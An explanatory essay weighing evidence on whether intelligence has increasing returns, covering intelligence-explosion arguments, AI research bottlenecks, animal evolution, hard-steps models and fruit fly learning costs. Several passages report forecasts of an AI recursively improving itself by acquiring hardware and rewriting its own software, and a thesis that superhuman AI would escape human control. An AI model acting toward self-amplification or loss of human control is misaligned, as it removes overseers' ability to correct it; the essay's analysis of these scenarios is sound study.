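# Does Intelligence Have Increasing Returns? The Evidence from Animals, People and Machines

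## What would it mean for intelligence to have increasing returns?

Intelligence has increasing returns if each gain in it adds more to what an agent can do than the previous gain did. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as an animal, a person, a company or a computer program. The question bears on a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect that a machine somewhat smarter than any human would quickly get far ahead of everyone else, because it could use its lead to extend it, for instance by designing a still smarter machine. Critics reply that animals have evolved for hundreds of millions of years without any becoming superintelligent, and that people with very high scores on intelligence tests do not run the world.

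Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, described a newer form of the puzzle in 2026. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics, and Smith judged that machines smarter than people had arrived. Yet people still commuted to work, and productivity growth was decent but unremarkable. Laws, habits and slow organisations may limit what the machines achieve, or further gains in intelligence may bring smaller and smaller benefits. Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which changes little once the ball is nearly a sphere. He also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that many real-world outcomes, such as elections, are partly random and that trained humans already forecast them about as well as anyone could. On that view there is little *headroom*,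 which is the gap between the best present performance at a task and the best possible one.

### Two meanings of intelligence

People in this dispute use "intelligence" in both a broad and a narrow sense, and some of their disagreement comes from switching between the two.

The standard wording of the broad sense comes from two computer scientists, Legg and Hutter (2007). In *Universal Intelligence*, they looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common: an individual, a goal, and surroundings that the individual does not fully know in advance. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition fits a dog or a chatbot as well as a person, because it does not specify how the agent achieves its goals. A survey of the field, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), notes that later authors built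 on this definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives a similar one in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so an agent also counts as smarter if it finds an equally good solution with less time and computation.

The narrow sense comes from testing people. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well at one kind of mental task, such as reasoning, tend to do well at others, such as spatial puzzles. He called the common element the general factor, or *g*. An IQ test estimates it by sampling many kinds of task. The correlation describes differences between humans and need not hold for anything else. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that language models can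 beat the average person on IQ tests without having the broad competence such a score suggests in a human.

The choice of sense matters because the broad one can make the answer trivial. If success is the measure of intelligence, smarter agents succeed more by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, observed that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's definition partly avoids this objection because it covers many environments and Stalin triumphed in one, but it still measures intelligence by success. They remark that if the number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. To find out whether greater ability leads to greater success, one has to measure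 ability separately, such as with a test score for a person or a learning experiment for an animal.

### Returns on resources, on ability and on reinvestment

A *marginal return* is the gain from one more unit of an input, given how much is already there. Returns are *increasing* if each further unit yields more than the last, and *diminishing* if it yields less. Marginal returns can rise over one range of the input and fall over the next. For example, a second person makes it possible to carry a sofa that one person cannot lift, but a tenth would get in the way.

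Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, brought this vocabulary into the discussion of AI with *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which proposed that people ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists ask about the marginal returns to labour. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. The return to intelligence likewise depends on what else is in short supply. Amodei's list of what can limit a very intelligent agent includes a lack of data, the speed at which cells grow and experiments finish, the need for other people's consent, and the unpredictability of some systems. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of ingenious theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. He expects such limits to be tightest at first and to loosen as intelligent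 agents find ways around them, for example by replacing an experiment on live animals with one in a dish.

People who argue about "the returns to intelligence" may have any of three quantities in mind:

- The *return on resources* is the cognitive ability that an agent gains from more neurons, energy or computing power. A chess app that thinks for ten seconds a move plays better than one that thinks for one second, and the return is how much better.
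- The *return on ability* is the success that an agent gains from more cognitive ability, whether one counts success in offspring, income, discoveries or power. A superb driver in a traffic jam gets home no earlier than a mediocre one. On an empty mountain road the superb driver gains minutes.
- The *return on reinvestment* is the further ability that an agent gains by using the ability it has to improve itself or its successors. A child who has learned to read can read books, and becomes a better reader by doing so.

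A steep curve for one of these is little evidence about the others. For example, the chess app may gain a great deal from a faster chip but have no way to rewrite its own program.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) estimates the return on ability in scientific research. He models research as a long list of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, in which the slow tasks hold back overall progress. Machines and other non-labour inputs take about a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, and bottlenecks were of moderate strength, research would speed up by at most 2.25 times. Eliminating a third of the work makes the remainder go 1.5 times as fast, and moving the freed third of the budget to the human tasks gives another factor of 1.5. The limit rises if machines also take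 over tasks from people, to fourfold with a quarter of the human tasks automated and 225-fold with 90% automated. In this model, then, widening the range of tasks machines can do speeds up research more than making them better at the tasks they already do. Jones takes his value for the strength of the bottlenecks from a study of how human teams combine their members' abilities, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation.

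### Why the shape of a curve depends on the units

Whether a curve bends up or down depends on what the axes measure, and ability has no natural unit as length or weight does.

IQ is the clearest example of a scale whose steps are equal only because its designers made them so. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern testers rank a person within a population and convert the rank to a score on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the most common version, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 115 is higher than about 84% of people's scores, 130 is higher than about 98%, and 145 is higher than about 99.9%. But the step from 130 to 145 may not add as much problem-solving power as the step from 115 to 130. If everyone became twice as good at solving problems, the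 average score on a newly calibrated test would still be 100. An "IQ of 10,000", a figure that Chollet mocks, would be 660 standard deviations above the mean, too rare to occur in any population.

The *Elo rating* of chess players has a firmer meaning, because a fixed gap in points means fixed odds between two players. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Even so, whether returns appear to increase can depend on whether they are measured in points or odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a program starts on one computer and gains 120 points each time its computing power doubles. Returns in points diminish, because the first 120 points take one extra computer, the next 120 take two, and the next take four. But a gain of 120 points also doubles the odds against a fixed opponent, so each extra computer adds the same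 amount to the odds, and returns are constant. If each doubling of computing power brought 240 points, the same additions would show diminishing returns in points and increasing returns in odds.

Error rates work in a similar way. If a system's failure rate falls from 10% of tasks to 1%, and then to 0.1%, each improvement cuts mistakes tenfold. Measured by accuracy, however, returns diminish, because the first improvement adds 9 percentage points and the second only 0.9. Which measure matters depends on the job. Someone who asks a single question will barely notice the second improvement. But a job of 100 steps that fails if any step fails has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of success at 90% accuracy per step, 37% at 99%, and 90% at 99.9%, so the second improvement raises the chance of success more than the first. A third tenfold cut in errors would add only about 9 points, because the chance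 of success is already 90%.

One way out is to measure how inputs with units, such as neurons, watts and dollars, affect outcomes with units, such as offspring, income and games won. Stretching the scale of ability distorts the return on resources and the return on ability in opposite directions, so the distortions cancel when we relate inputs directly to outcomes. A claim that ability itself grows exponentially still depends on the scale. It presupposes a single scale of intelligence, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such scale is arbitrary because intelligence has many dimensions. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that several recent models of self-improving AI avoid the problem by tracking how efficiently a system uses its computers. He says they describe an efficiency explosion, and that a real intelligence explosion remains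 to be modelled.

### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's three cases

The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. He made the argument, usually dated to 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can. Those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

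The argument is about the return on reinvestment. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may not add up to much. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine is better than the one before it, but the improvements level off about 21% above the first machine. Good needed a further premise about how large the improvements stay. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls this premise the proportionality thesis, which says that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that one can design.

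Yudkowsky illustrates the possibilities with a nuclear reactor, though he warns that he is not arguing from analogy. In a pile of uranium, each neutron leads on average to some number *k* of new neutrons. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the pile down. The doubling was that slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the gain per round.

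Yudkowsky uses the term *fizzle* for the case where reinvestment dies out. The argument for it is that most problems involve searching through exponentially many possibilities, so ability grows only as the logarithm of the work an agent puts in. An AI that spends *w* units of work on itself gains log(*w*). If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)). With a million units of work, the first result is about 13.8, and the second differs from it only in the fifth decimal place. But adding log(*w*) to *w* assumes that one point of ability lets an agent do one unit of work, which is the units problem again. The fizzle therefore requires a weak return on ability as well as a weak return on resources. If points of ability were like Elo points, so that each fixed step multiplied the work an agent could do, logarithmic gains in ability could still produce growing amounts of work.

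In the *combustion* case, growth is steady. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as clever people reinvested what they earned and discovered, and AI adds to this process. No single system contributes more than a tiny share of the total, so growth speeds up gradually and everyone has some time to react. In the *explosion* case, reinvestment leads to runaway growth. Yudkowsky's argument here starts from human ancestry. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he admits the comparison is very oversimplified. He adds that humans invented farming, science and computers but could not use the proceeds to build bigger or faster brains. An AI could buy more hardware and rewrite its own software. The dispute is over whether such investments would keep producing gains, and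 it cannot be resolved from human history because humans never had the option.

Economists now use a similar threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask by what percentage the pace of discovery rises when the level of technology rises by 1%. If the answer is less than 1%, growth slows; if it is 1%, growth is exponential; if it is more, growth accelerates without further outside help. They roughly estimate that AI research is currently below this threshold but moving towards it.

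### Increasing returns and outpacing everyone else

Even if we knew the shape of the curve, we could not predict from it alone which agent would beat its rivals, because that depends on how they compare with each other.

An agent can beat its rivals even when intelligence has diminishing returns. A chess program that needs twice the computing power for every further 100 Elo points faces steeply diminishing returns on that scale. But if its owner can afford four more doublings than a rival can, it leads by 400 points and wins at odds of ten to one. A far smaller lead is enough when the best bidder or the first inventor takes the whole prize. An agent can also gain an advantage through numbers. Smith points out that people can build more data centres and run more AI systems side by side, whereas the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate. AI could therefore come to do most of the world's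 thinking even if no single system were much smarter than a person.

An agent can also fail to win under increasing returns because it starts too small. An agent with a millionth of the world's output needs about twenty doublings to match the rest of the world. If each doubling came faster than the last but growth stopped after ten, the agent would have had increasing returns throughout and grown a thousandfold, yet would still produce only a thousandth as much as everyone else. Ord thinks any real explosion would level off somewhere, but how high is an open question. The gains may also go to others. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, as Patel recounts, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

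Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares hold that building superhuman AI would by default end with humans losing control of it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out this thesis from their 2025 book. The economist Robin Hanson expects faster growth across the whole economy, with no single system in the lead. He and Yudkowsky began debating the matter in 2008, and their joint volume collects the debate. Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is much room to outperform skilled humans in most fields. Amodei and Jones emphasize bottlenecks, and Amodei rejects both an overnight transformation and the view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Patel expects automated firms to beat their competitors through ordinary commercial competition, without any one AI outthinking the world.

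## If intelligence pays so well, why are there no superintelligent animals?

Animals with nervous systems have been evolving for more than half a billion years, but only one species has developed science. Some critics of the intelligence explosion conclude that extra intelligence soon stops being worth the resources it requires. Their argument has three versions, which rest on different premises.

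The most common version is about natural selection. It uses the biological notion of *fitness*, an organism's expected contribution of genes to later generations.

1. If more intelligence kept bringing much more fitness, natural selection would have kept increasing it.
2. Selection has acted on animal brains for hundreds of millions of years, in a vast number of species.
3. No animal has become superintelligent.
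4. Therefore, beyond some modest level, more intelligence does not bring much more fitness.

Another version, from Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), compares species with each other. Grace's piece lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

1. If intelligence were an overwhelming advantage, clever species would gain control over stupid ones.
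2. Elephants are far cleverer than gnats, but they do not rule gnats or have obviously more control over their surroundings.
3. Therefore intelligence is not an overwhelming advantage.

The remaining version is about trade-offs. Its best-known statement is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay in The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly.

1. No organism does best in every environment, because what helps in one place hurts in another.
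2. Minds face the same trade-offs, so getting better at one kind of thinking means getting worse at another.
3. Therefore no mind can outdo all others at everything.

### Why a halt in selection says little about benefits

The conclusion about selection does not follow, because its premises leave out the disadvantages of a larger or better brain. Selection favours such a brain only while each further enlargement or improvement adds more offspring than it takes away. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, mention higher energy use and slower growth to adulthood among the disadvantages. They add that in a very dangerous habitat an animal may not live long enough to benefit from its learning.

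The point at which brains stopped growing is weak evidence about whether intelligence has increasing returns, as two imaginary species show. In a parrot, the burden of each extra gram of brain reduces offspring by 2%, while the added intelligence from successive grams increases offspring by 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Selection adds two grams, and the third only breaks even. In a monkey, successive grams have increasing returns of 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, but their burdens are 1%, 2%, 4% and 7%. Selection again adds two grams, so fossils of the two species would show the same halt. If the burden of every gram were only 1%, the parrot would gain nothing from a fourth gram, whereas the monkey would gain more from each gram than from the one before. Inferring diminishing returns from the halt therefore assumes that real animals are like the parrot. The difference matters for machines because the need to find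 food and fit through a birth canal does not limit their size.

The benefit of a mental skill also depends on what an animal can already do. Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own by very slight differences, but they will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like theirs. The likely explanation, which the biologist Anna Dornhaus gives in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, is that warblers are so good at rejecting the eggs that they rarely encounter a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for recognising one. She also describes cactus bees in the American Southwest that feed on a single species of cactus and know its flowers from birth. A bumblebee has to spend time learning what a flower is, so if the habitat never changes, the bee that cannot learn does better.

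### Why selection is slow and misses good designs

Selection may also fail to produce a useful trait because it works slowly. A gene variant has reached *fixation* when every member of a population carries it. Suppose a new mutation raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of *N* individuals. Yudkowsky quotes the standard approximations that the mutation has a probability of about 2*s* of reaching fixation and that, if it does, fixation takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. The probability is low because the mutation starts in a single individual, which may die young or happen not to pass it on.

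A mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 has about a 6% chance of fixation, so on average it must arise about 17 times before it succeeds. Fixation then takes about 2 ln(500,000)/0.03, or 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years, longer than people have farmed. A mutation with a 0.1% advantage would have a 0.2% chance of fixation and need about 26,000 generations. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that each 2% improvement in car engines had a 4% chance of being adopted and took a thousand generations to adopt.

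Many mutations can spread at once if they do not depend on each other. But if one mutation helps only animals that already carry another, it cannot spread widely until the other is common. A complicated organ requires many such mutations in sequence, so it takes a long time to evolve.

This arithmetic is a good explanation of why people are not cleverer than they are, but a poor one of why no other animal became superintelligent long ago. In half a billion years, a species that breeds once a year could go through more than 500,000 such fixations in a row, so lack of time cannot have stopped every species.

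A more serious limitation is that natural selection can reach a good design only through intermediate forms that each help the animal that has them. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel. Wheels are efficient, and one appears in ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use to carry energy. But evolution has produced them only a handful of times, because half a wheel is no use. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it. Wheels also need fairly flat ground, which may be part of the reason that no animal has them. The lack of wheeled animals therefore doesn't show that wheels are useless. Larger brains could face the same obstacle as wheels. If the first extra gram of brain reduces an animal's fitness, selection will reject it, even if five extra grams together would increase fitness.

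### Elephants and gnats

Grace's comparison depends on whether success means numbers or power over the environment, though elephants do badly by both measures. Insects far outnumber mammals. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that there are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, compared with fewer than 10<sup>10</sup> humans. Humans have by far the most power over the environment. Dornhaus notes that our domesticated mammals outweigh all wild land mammals by about ten to one.

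Comparing elephants with gnats is also a poor test of the return on intelligence, because they differ in size, lifespan, diet and much else, and seldom compete for the same things. A fair test would compare animals that differ only in intelligence. Even that would cover only the range between a gnat and an elephant. People are more intelligent than elephants and now decide whether wild elephants survive, so the return on intelligence might be small up to the elephant's level and large above it.

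Grace's example refutes the simple claim that any lead in intelligence brings control. She thinks humans owe their power mainly to knowledge they share and accumulate. If so, even the contrast between humans and elephants overstates what a single clever individual can do.

### No free lunch

Kelly denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things passably and none very well. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay that replies to Kelly, reports that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has made this trade-off explicit. Hoel thinks of mental skills as sliders, most of them linked so that raising one lowers others.

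The phrase "no free lunch" comes from theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. They showed that no method of searching for solutions does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that one weather forecaster always predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and another always predicts the opposite. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of wet and dry. If all eight are equally likely, both forecasters will be right half the time. But in most real climates wet days tend to follow wet days, so the first forecaster will be right more often.

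The theorem is true, but it gives equal weight to every imaginable problem, and the vast majority of those have no pattern. Real problems come from one world with stable laws. The theorem allows one mind to be better than another at every problem that arises in this world, as long as it is worse at problems in worlds that do not exist. Humans already outperform lizards at an enormous range of tasks.

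Skills trade off against each other when they share a fixed resource. Neurons that store the location of acorns cannot also process speech, but having more neurons can improve both skills. The essay replying to Kelly and Hoel points out that in people, mental abilities mostly rise and fall together, a correlation that Spearman called *g*. If skills mostly came at each other's expense, people who are good at one would tend to be bad at others. A machine might also switch between ways of thinking as the task required, whereas a person cannot temporarily weaken their memory to become more creative. Kelly may still be right that a specialised system will usually beat a general one of the same size at its specialty, but that would not protect humans from a general system that was better than they are at the tasks that matter in a conflict.

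### One such animal exists

A simple reply to the argument from selection is that humans did become superintelligent by the standards of all other animals. Critics can reply that no animal has gone further than humans, but the first species able to ask why would necessarily be the most intelligent so far. Humans went from stone tools to computers in two or three million years, which left little time for a second species to catch up or for humans to evolve much further.

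Kelly asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Nothing rules this out, but the timing doesn't support it. If people had stayed at their present level of intelligence for 50 million years, that would suggest a ceiling, or at least a stable balance of benefits and drawbacks. Dornhaus dates the first clear signs of fully human inventiveness to about 50,000 years ago, though other estimates go back 250,000. Fifty thousand years is about 2,000 human generations, enough for only two mutations, each with a 3% advantage, to spread through the whole population one after the other.

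The writer James Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that intelligence stops at the human level everywhere in the universe. He thinks that once animals are clever enough for language and culture, culture holds their groups together and natural selection stops. But culture does not seem to have ended selection. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 study which found that genetic change in humans may have sped up a hundredfold since farming began, partly through changes such as the ability to digest milk. Even if Miles were right, human intelligence would have stopped growing because selection stopped, which would not be evidence that a more intelligent agent could achieve little more.

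### Why humans have no near rivals

Yudkowsky argues that the missing animals are evidence against diminishing returns, because one species is far ahead of all the others. If further evolution had added less and less intelligence, he says, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have nearly caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over the world by having much better poison than the rest. If intelligence were similar, we would expect several species at roughly our level. Turning a simple protolanguage of words into a language with grammar would have been much harder than inventing the protolanguage, so chimpanzees would have had time to start using words while our ancestors were struggling with grammar.

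Shulman and Bostrom describe another way to end up with a single leader, in which the first species to reach human-level intelligence prevents others from doing so. They note that humans occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user and have caused mass extinctions, which they say include those of all other hominids. If this pattern is usual, most civilisations will find no equals on their own planet, even where such intelligence evolves easily.

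The idea that the first arrival suppresses its competitors accounts for part of the evidence. Modern humans had near-equal rivals, such as the Neanderthals, until roughly 40,000 years ago, and those rivals disappeared after modern humans arrived. But suppression does not explain why more distant species were so far behind to begin with. Australia had no hominids until some 50,000 years ago, and the Americas had none until much later. Even without hominids to suppress them, no animals there came close to inventing language. So the wide gap between humans and all living animals still counts in favour of Yudkowsky's argument.

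The gap has other possible causes, however. We should expect near-equal competitors only if the species are under similar pressure to improve. Many unrelated animals benefit from being poisonous, but perhaps few would benefit from being much cleverer. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on the brain was probably much stronger in our ancestors than in those of chimpanzees, in which case constant returns would be enough to produce a large gap. He does rule out sharply diminishing fitness returns, because mutations with tiny advantages hardly ever spread. If the advantage of each improvement fell from 3% to 0.03%, its chance of spreading to the whole population would fall to 0.06%, and doing so would take about 87,500 generations. Our line split from that of chimpanzees only a few hundred thousand generations ago.

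That reasoning applies to fitness, which can rise for reasons that have little to do with solving problems. Dornhaus favours one such reason, sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates. She takes from the psychologist Geoffrey Miller the hypothesis that the human brain evolved this way, like a peacock's tail. This would explain why the brain grew quickly, why no related species has one like it, and why early humans did not become more numerous as their brains grew. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could turn small mental advantages into disproportionately large reproductive ones. But the hypothesis has a weakness by Dornhaus's own standard, that a scientific explanation should predict how intelligent other species will be. Mating preferences that are essentially arbitrary could explain a large brain in one species and antlers in another, but we cannot use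 them to predict which species will get which.

### What observers are bound to see

Human-level intelligence may be a fluke. Dornhaus shows that we can learn little from counting how often it has evolved, because the success rate depends on what we count as a chance. If Earth had one chance to produce such intelligence, the success rate is 100%. If every species now living had its own chance, the rate is about one in 10 million.

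The count is also subject to an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises because only a planet that has produced observers has anyone to do the counting. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that either most planets with life go on to produce human-level intelligence or only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> does. In both cases, everyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where such intelligence evolved.

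Philosophers disagree about what people may infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. Someone wakes up in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists. A room number of 10 or lower is certain after heads and has a 1% chance after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that existing is evidence for worlds with more people. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before the person looks at the room number, so the two effects cancel and both outcomes are equally likely.

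The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. In the example, it multiplies the odds by 10<sup>1000</sup>, whatever biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence doesn't help settle the question, so we need evidence that observers were not bound to find, such as the timing of evolution.

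In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew attention to an apparent coincidence in the timing of human evolution. Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce people, and in roughly another billion the brightening Sun will make the planet too hot for complex life. Evolution therefore used most of the time available, even though genetic mutation has nothing to do with how long a star lasts. Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than this, it should have appeared early in Earth's history. If it usually takes far longer than a planet has, almost no planets produce it, and the few that do probably produce it late. He concluded that intelligent life is rare.

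In Carter's model, evolution has to get through several *hard steps*, each of which would on average take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. Robin Hanson compares this to picking five locks within an hour by trial and error. The few people who succeed spend about as long, on average, on a lock that would normally take ten hours as on one that would take a hundred. We therefore can't tell from a success how hard each step was. We can roughly estimate the number of hard steps, though, because the time left at the end is about the total time divided by one more than that number. With 5 billion years in total and 1 billion left, the estimate is four. Carter's 2007 update, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, suggests five or six.

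Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned the argument into a statistical model. They assumed four necessary transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They began with deliberately broad assumptions about how long each usually takes, then updated them using dates from the fossil record and corrected for the observer selection effect. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The result partly reflects the starting assumptions. If a model starts by treating a billion years and a billion billion years as equally plausible, data that cannot rule out the longer time will leave it plausible. The team acknowledges that much narrower starting assumptions, or some other explanation for the long delays,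 would reverse the conclusion.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer such an explanation in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They propose that humans, and some earlier forms of life, could not have survived on the early Earth, and that the right conditions arrived one after another on geological timescales. On this account, people appeared late because Earth became habitable for them late, and no improbable event is needed to explain the timing. The researchers present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a disproof of it.

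The location of any hard step matters most for the returns to intelligence. A hard step before the first brains would make intelligent life rare but would have no bearing on what a cleverer brain can do. A hard step between apes and people would mean that our own large advance was luck. In Carter's model, the last hard step is equally likely to happen at any time from when it becomes possible until the end of the habitable period. Suppose that a billion habitable years remain. If the step to human intelligence became possible only with *Australopithecus*, an upright ape-like ancestor of about 5 million years ago, the chance that it would happen so soon was about 0.5%. If it had been possible for the 50 million years since our ancestors were at the level of mice, the chance was about 5%. Yudkowsky concludes from such intervals that getting from mice to humans was probably about as easy as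 it looks. But if the step had been possible since complex brains first appeared, perhaps 500 million years ago, the chance was about a third, and a hard final step to human intelligence would not be surprising.

### Clever birds, octopuses and whales

Intelligence that evolved outside our line of descent is better evidence, because observers would exist even if it had not evolved. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Shulman and Bostrom add crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line split about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Intelligence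 also evolved separately in dolphins and other whales.

Biologists call this *convergent evolution*. It indicates that fairly high intelligence is not a fluke once animals have nervous systems, and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks in very different ways of life. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes these animals as unbiased evidence. Shulman and Bostrom are more careful, because the animals all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, which may have had some lucky feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins already present in a common ancestor. An octopus brain might also be hard to improve further, just as a chess program is hard to turn into anything else.

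In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to read the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the level of a crow or octopus. That step may instead be hard. Or the common ancestor's type of brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and we see it because only such brains lead to observers.

Another possibility is that intelligence is very useful only in combination with something else, just as the pilots in Amodei's air force example are of little use without planes. Whales have large brains but nothing to grip a tool with. Octopuses have eight arms, but most live only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they have little time to learn and no parent to teach them.

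### How likely is the observed world?

The absence of animals cleverer than humans is weak evidence about whether intelligence has diminishing or increasing returns, because the first species able to ask the question would probably be the cleverest in either case. Two other facts are more informative: several lineages became moderately clever and stayed there, and one went far beyond the rest.

| Hypothesis | Several lineages stay moderately clever | One species is far ahead |
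|---|---|---|
| Intelligence brings steadily less fitness at every level | Likely | Unlikely, unless selection on our ancestors was unusual |
| Intelligence brings more and more fitness at every level, at low cost | Unlikely | Fairly likely, if the leader suppresses rivals |
| Intelligence pays modestly up to a threshold and very well beyond it | Likely | Likely, if few species reach the threshold |
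| The human brain is a fluke or a mating ornament | Likely | Likely |

The hypothesis that large gains are available at every level and require few extra resources fits the evidence worst. Crows, elephants and octopuses come from lineages that have had tens of millions of years or more to evolve, and none has had a runaway increase in intelligence. Such gains should also have produced intelligent life much earlier in Earth's history, unless the environment prevented it. The hypothesis of steadily diminishing returns fits better but does not predict the gap between humans and other animals. If, for illustration, a gap this wide has a one in ten chance under steadily diminishing returns and a one in two chance under a threshold, observing it multiplies the odds of a threshold relative to steadily diminishing returns by five. This moderate shift should be partly discounted because people came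 up with the idea of a threshold after seeing the gap it explains.

The threshold and fluke explanations fit the animal record equally well. If there is a threshold, the human advance is an example of increasing returns on ability over at least one range. If the brain is an ornament, it could have grown large without helping anyone survive, so we can't infer from its growth what more intelligence would achieve.

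## What does intelligence cost an animal, and when does it pay?

Fossils and family trees show how selection changed an animal's brain, but not how large the benefits and burdens of those changes were. To measure both, biologists have bred animals for faster learning or bigger brains. They have also tested individual animals in captivity, then followed them in the wild to see which did well.

### Flies and fish bred for ability

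Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They let flies lay eggs on orange and pineapple jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Several hours later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred from the flies that still avoided the flavor that had been bitter. Within 20 generations these flies learned faster and remembered longer than ordinary ones.

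Wild flies evidently had the genes for better learning, so something must have kept those genes rare. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) found that the larvae of fast learners did worse in competition with other larvae, which is one likely cause.

Using the ability to learn was also a burden. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, took five fast-learning lines of flies and five ordinary ones. They put 100 flies from each line in a training cage and another 100 in a comparison cage without quinine. In the training cages, the fruit made bitter with quinine changed every day for 24 days, so the flies had to keep relearning. From about the twelfth day, the fast learners in training laid fewer eggs than their relatives in the comparison cages, and the gap grew. The ordinary flies, which learned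 nothing measurable, laid as many eggs with training as without it, so contact with quinine can't explain the drop. Either learning used up energy, or conflicting memories made it harder for the flies to choose where to lay.

Long life and fast learning also seem to conflict in flies. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that long-lived flies learned almost 40% less well than other flies when young. But in *What are the costs of learning?* (2019), parasitic wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as ordinary wasps and had as many eggs and as much fat. The only sign of a disadvantage was that their fast learning slowly declined once the researchers stopped breeding for it.

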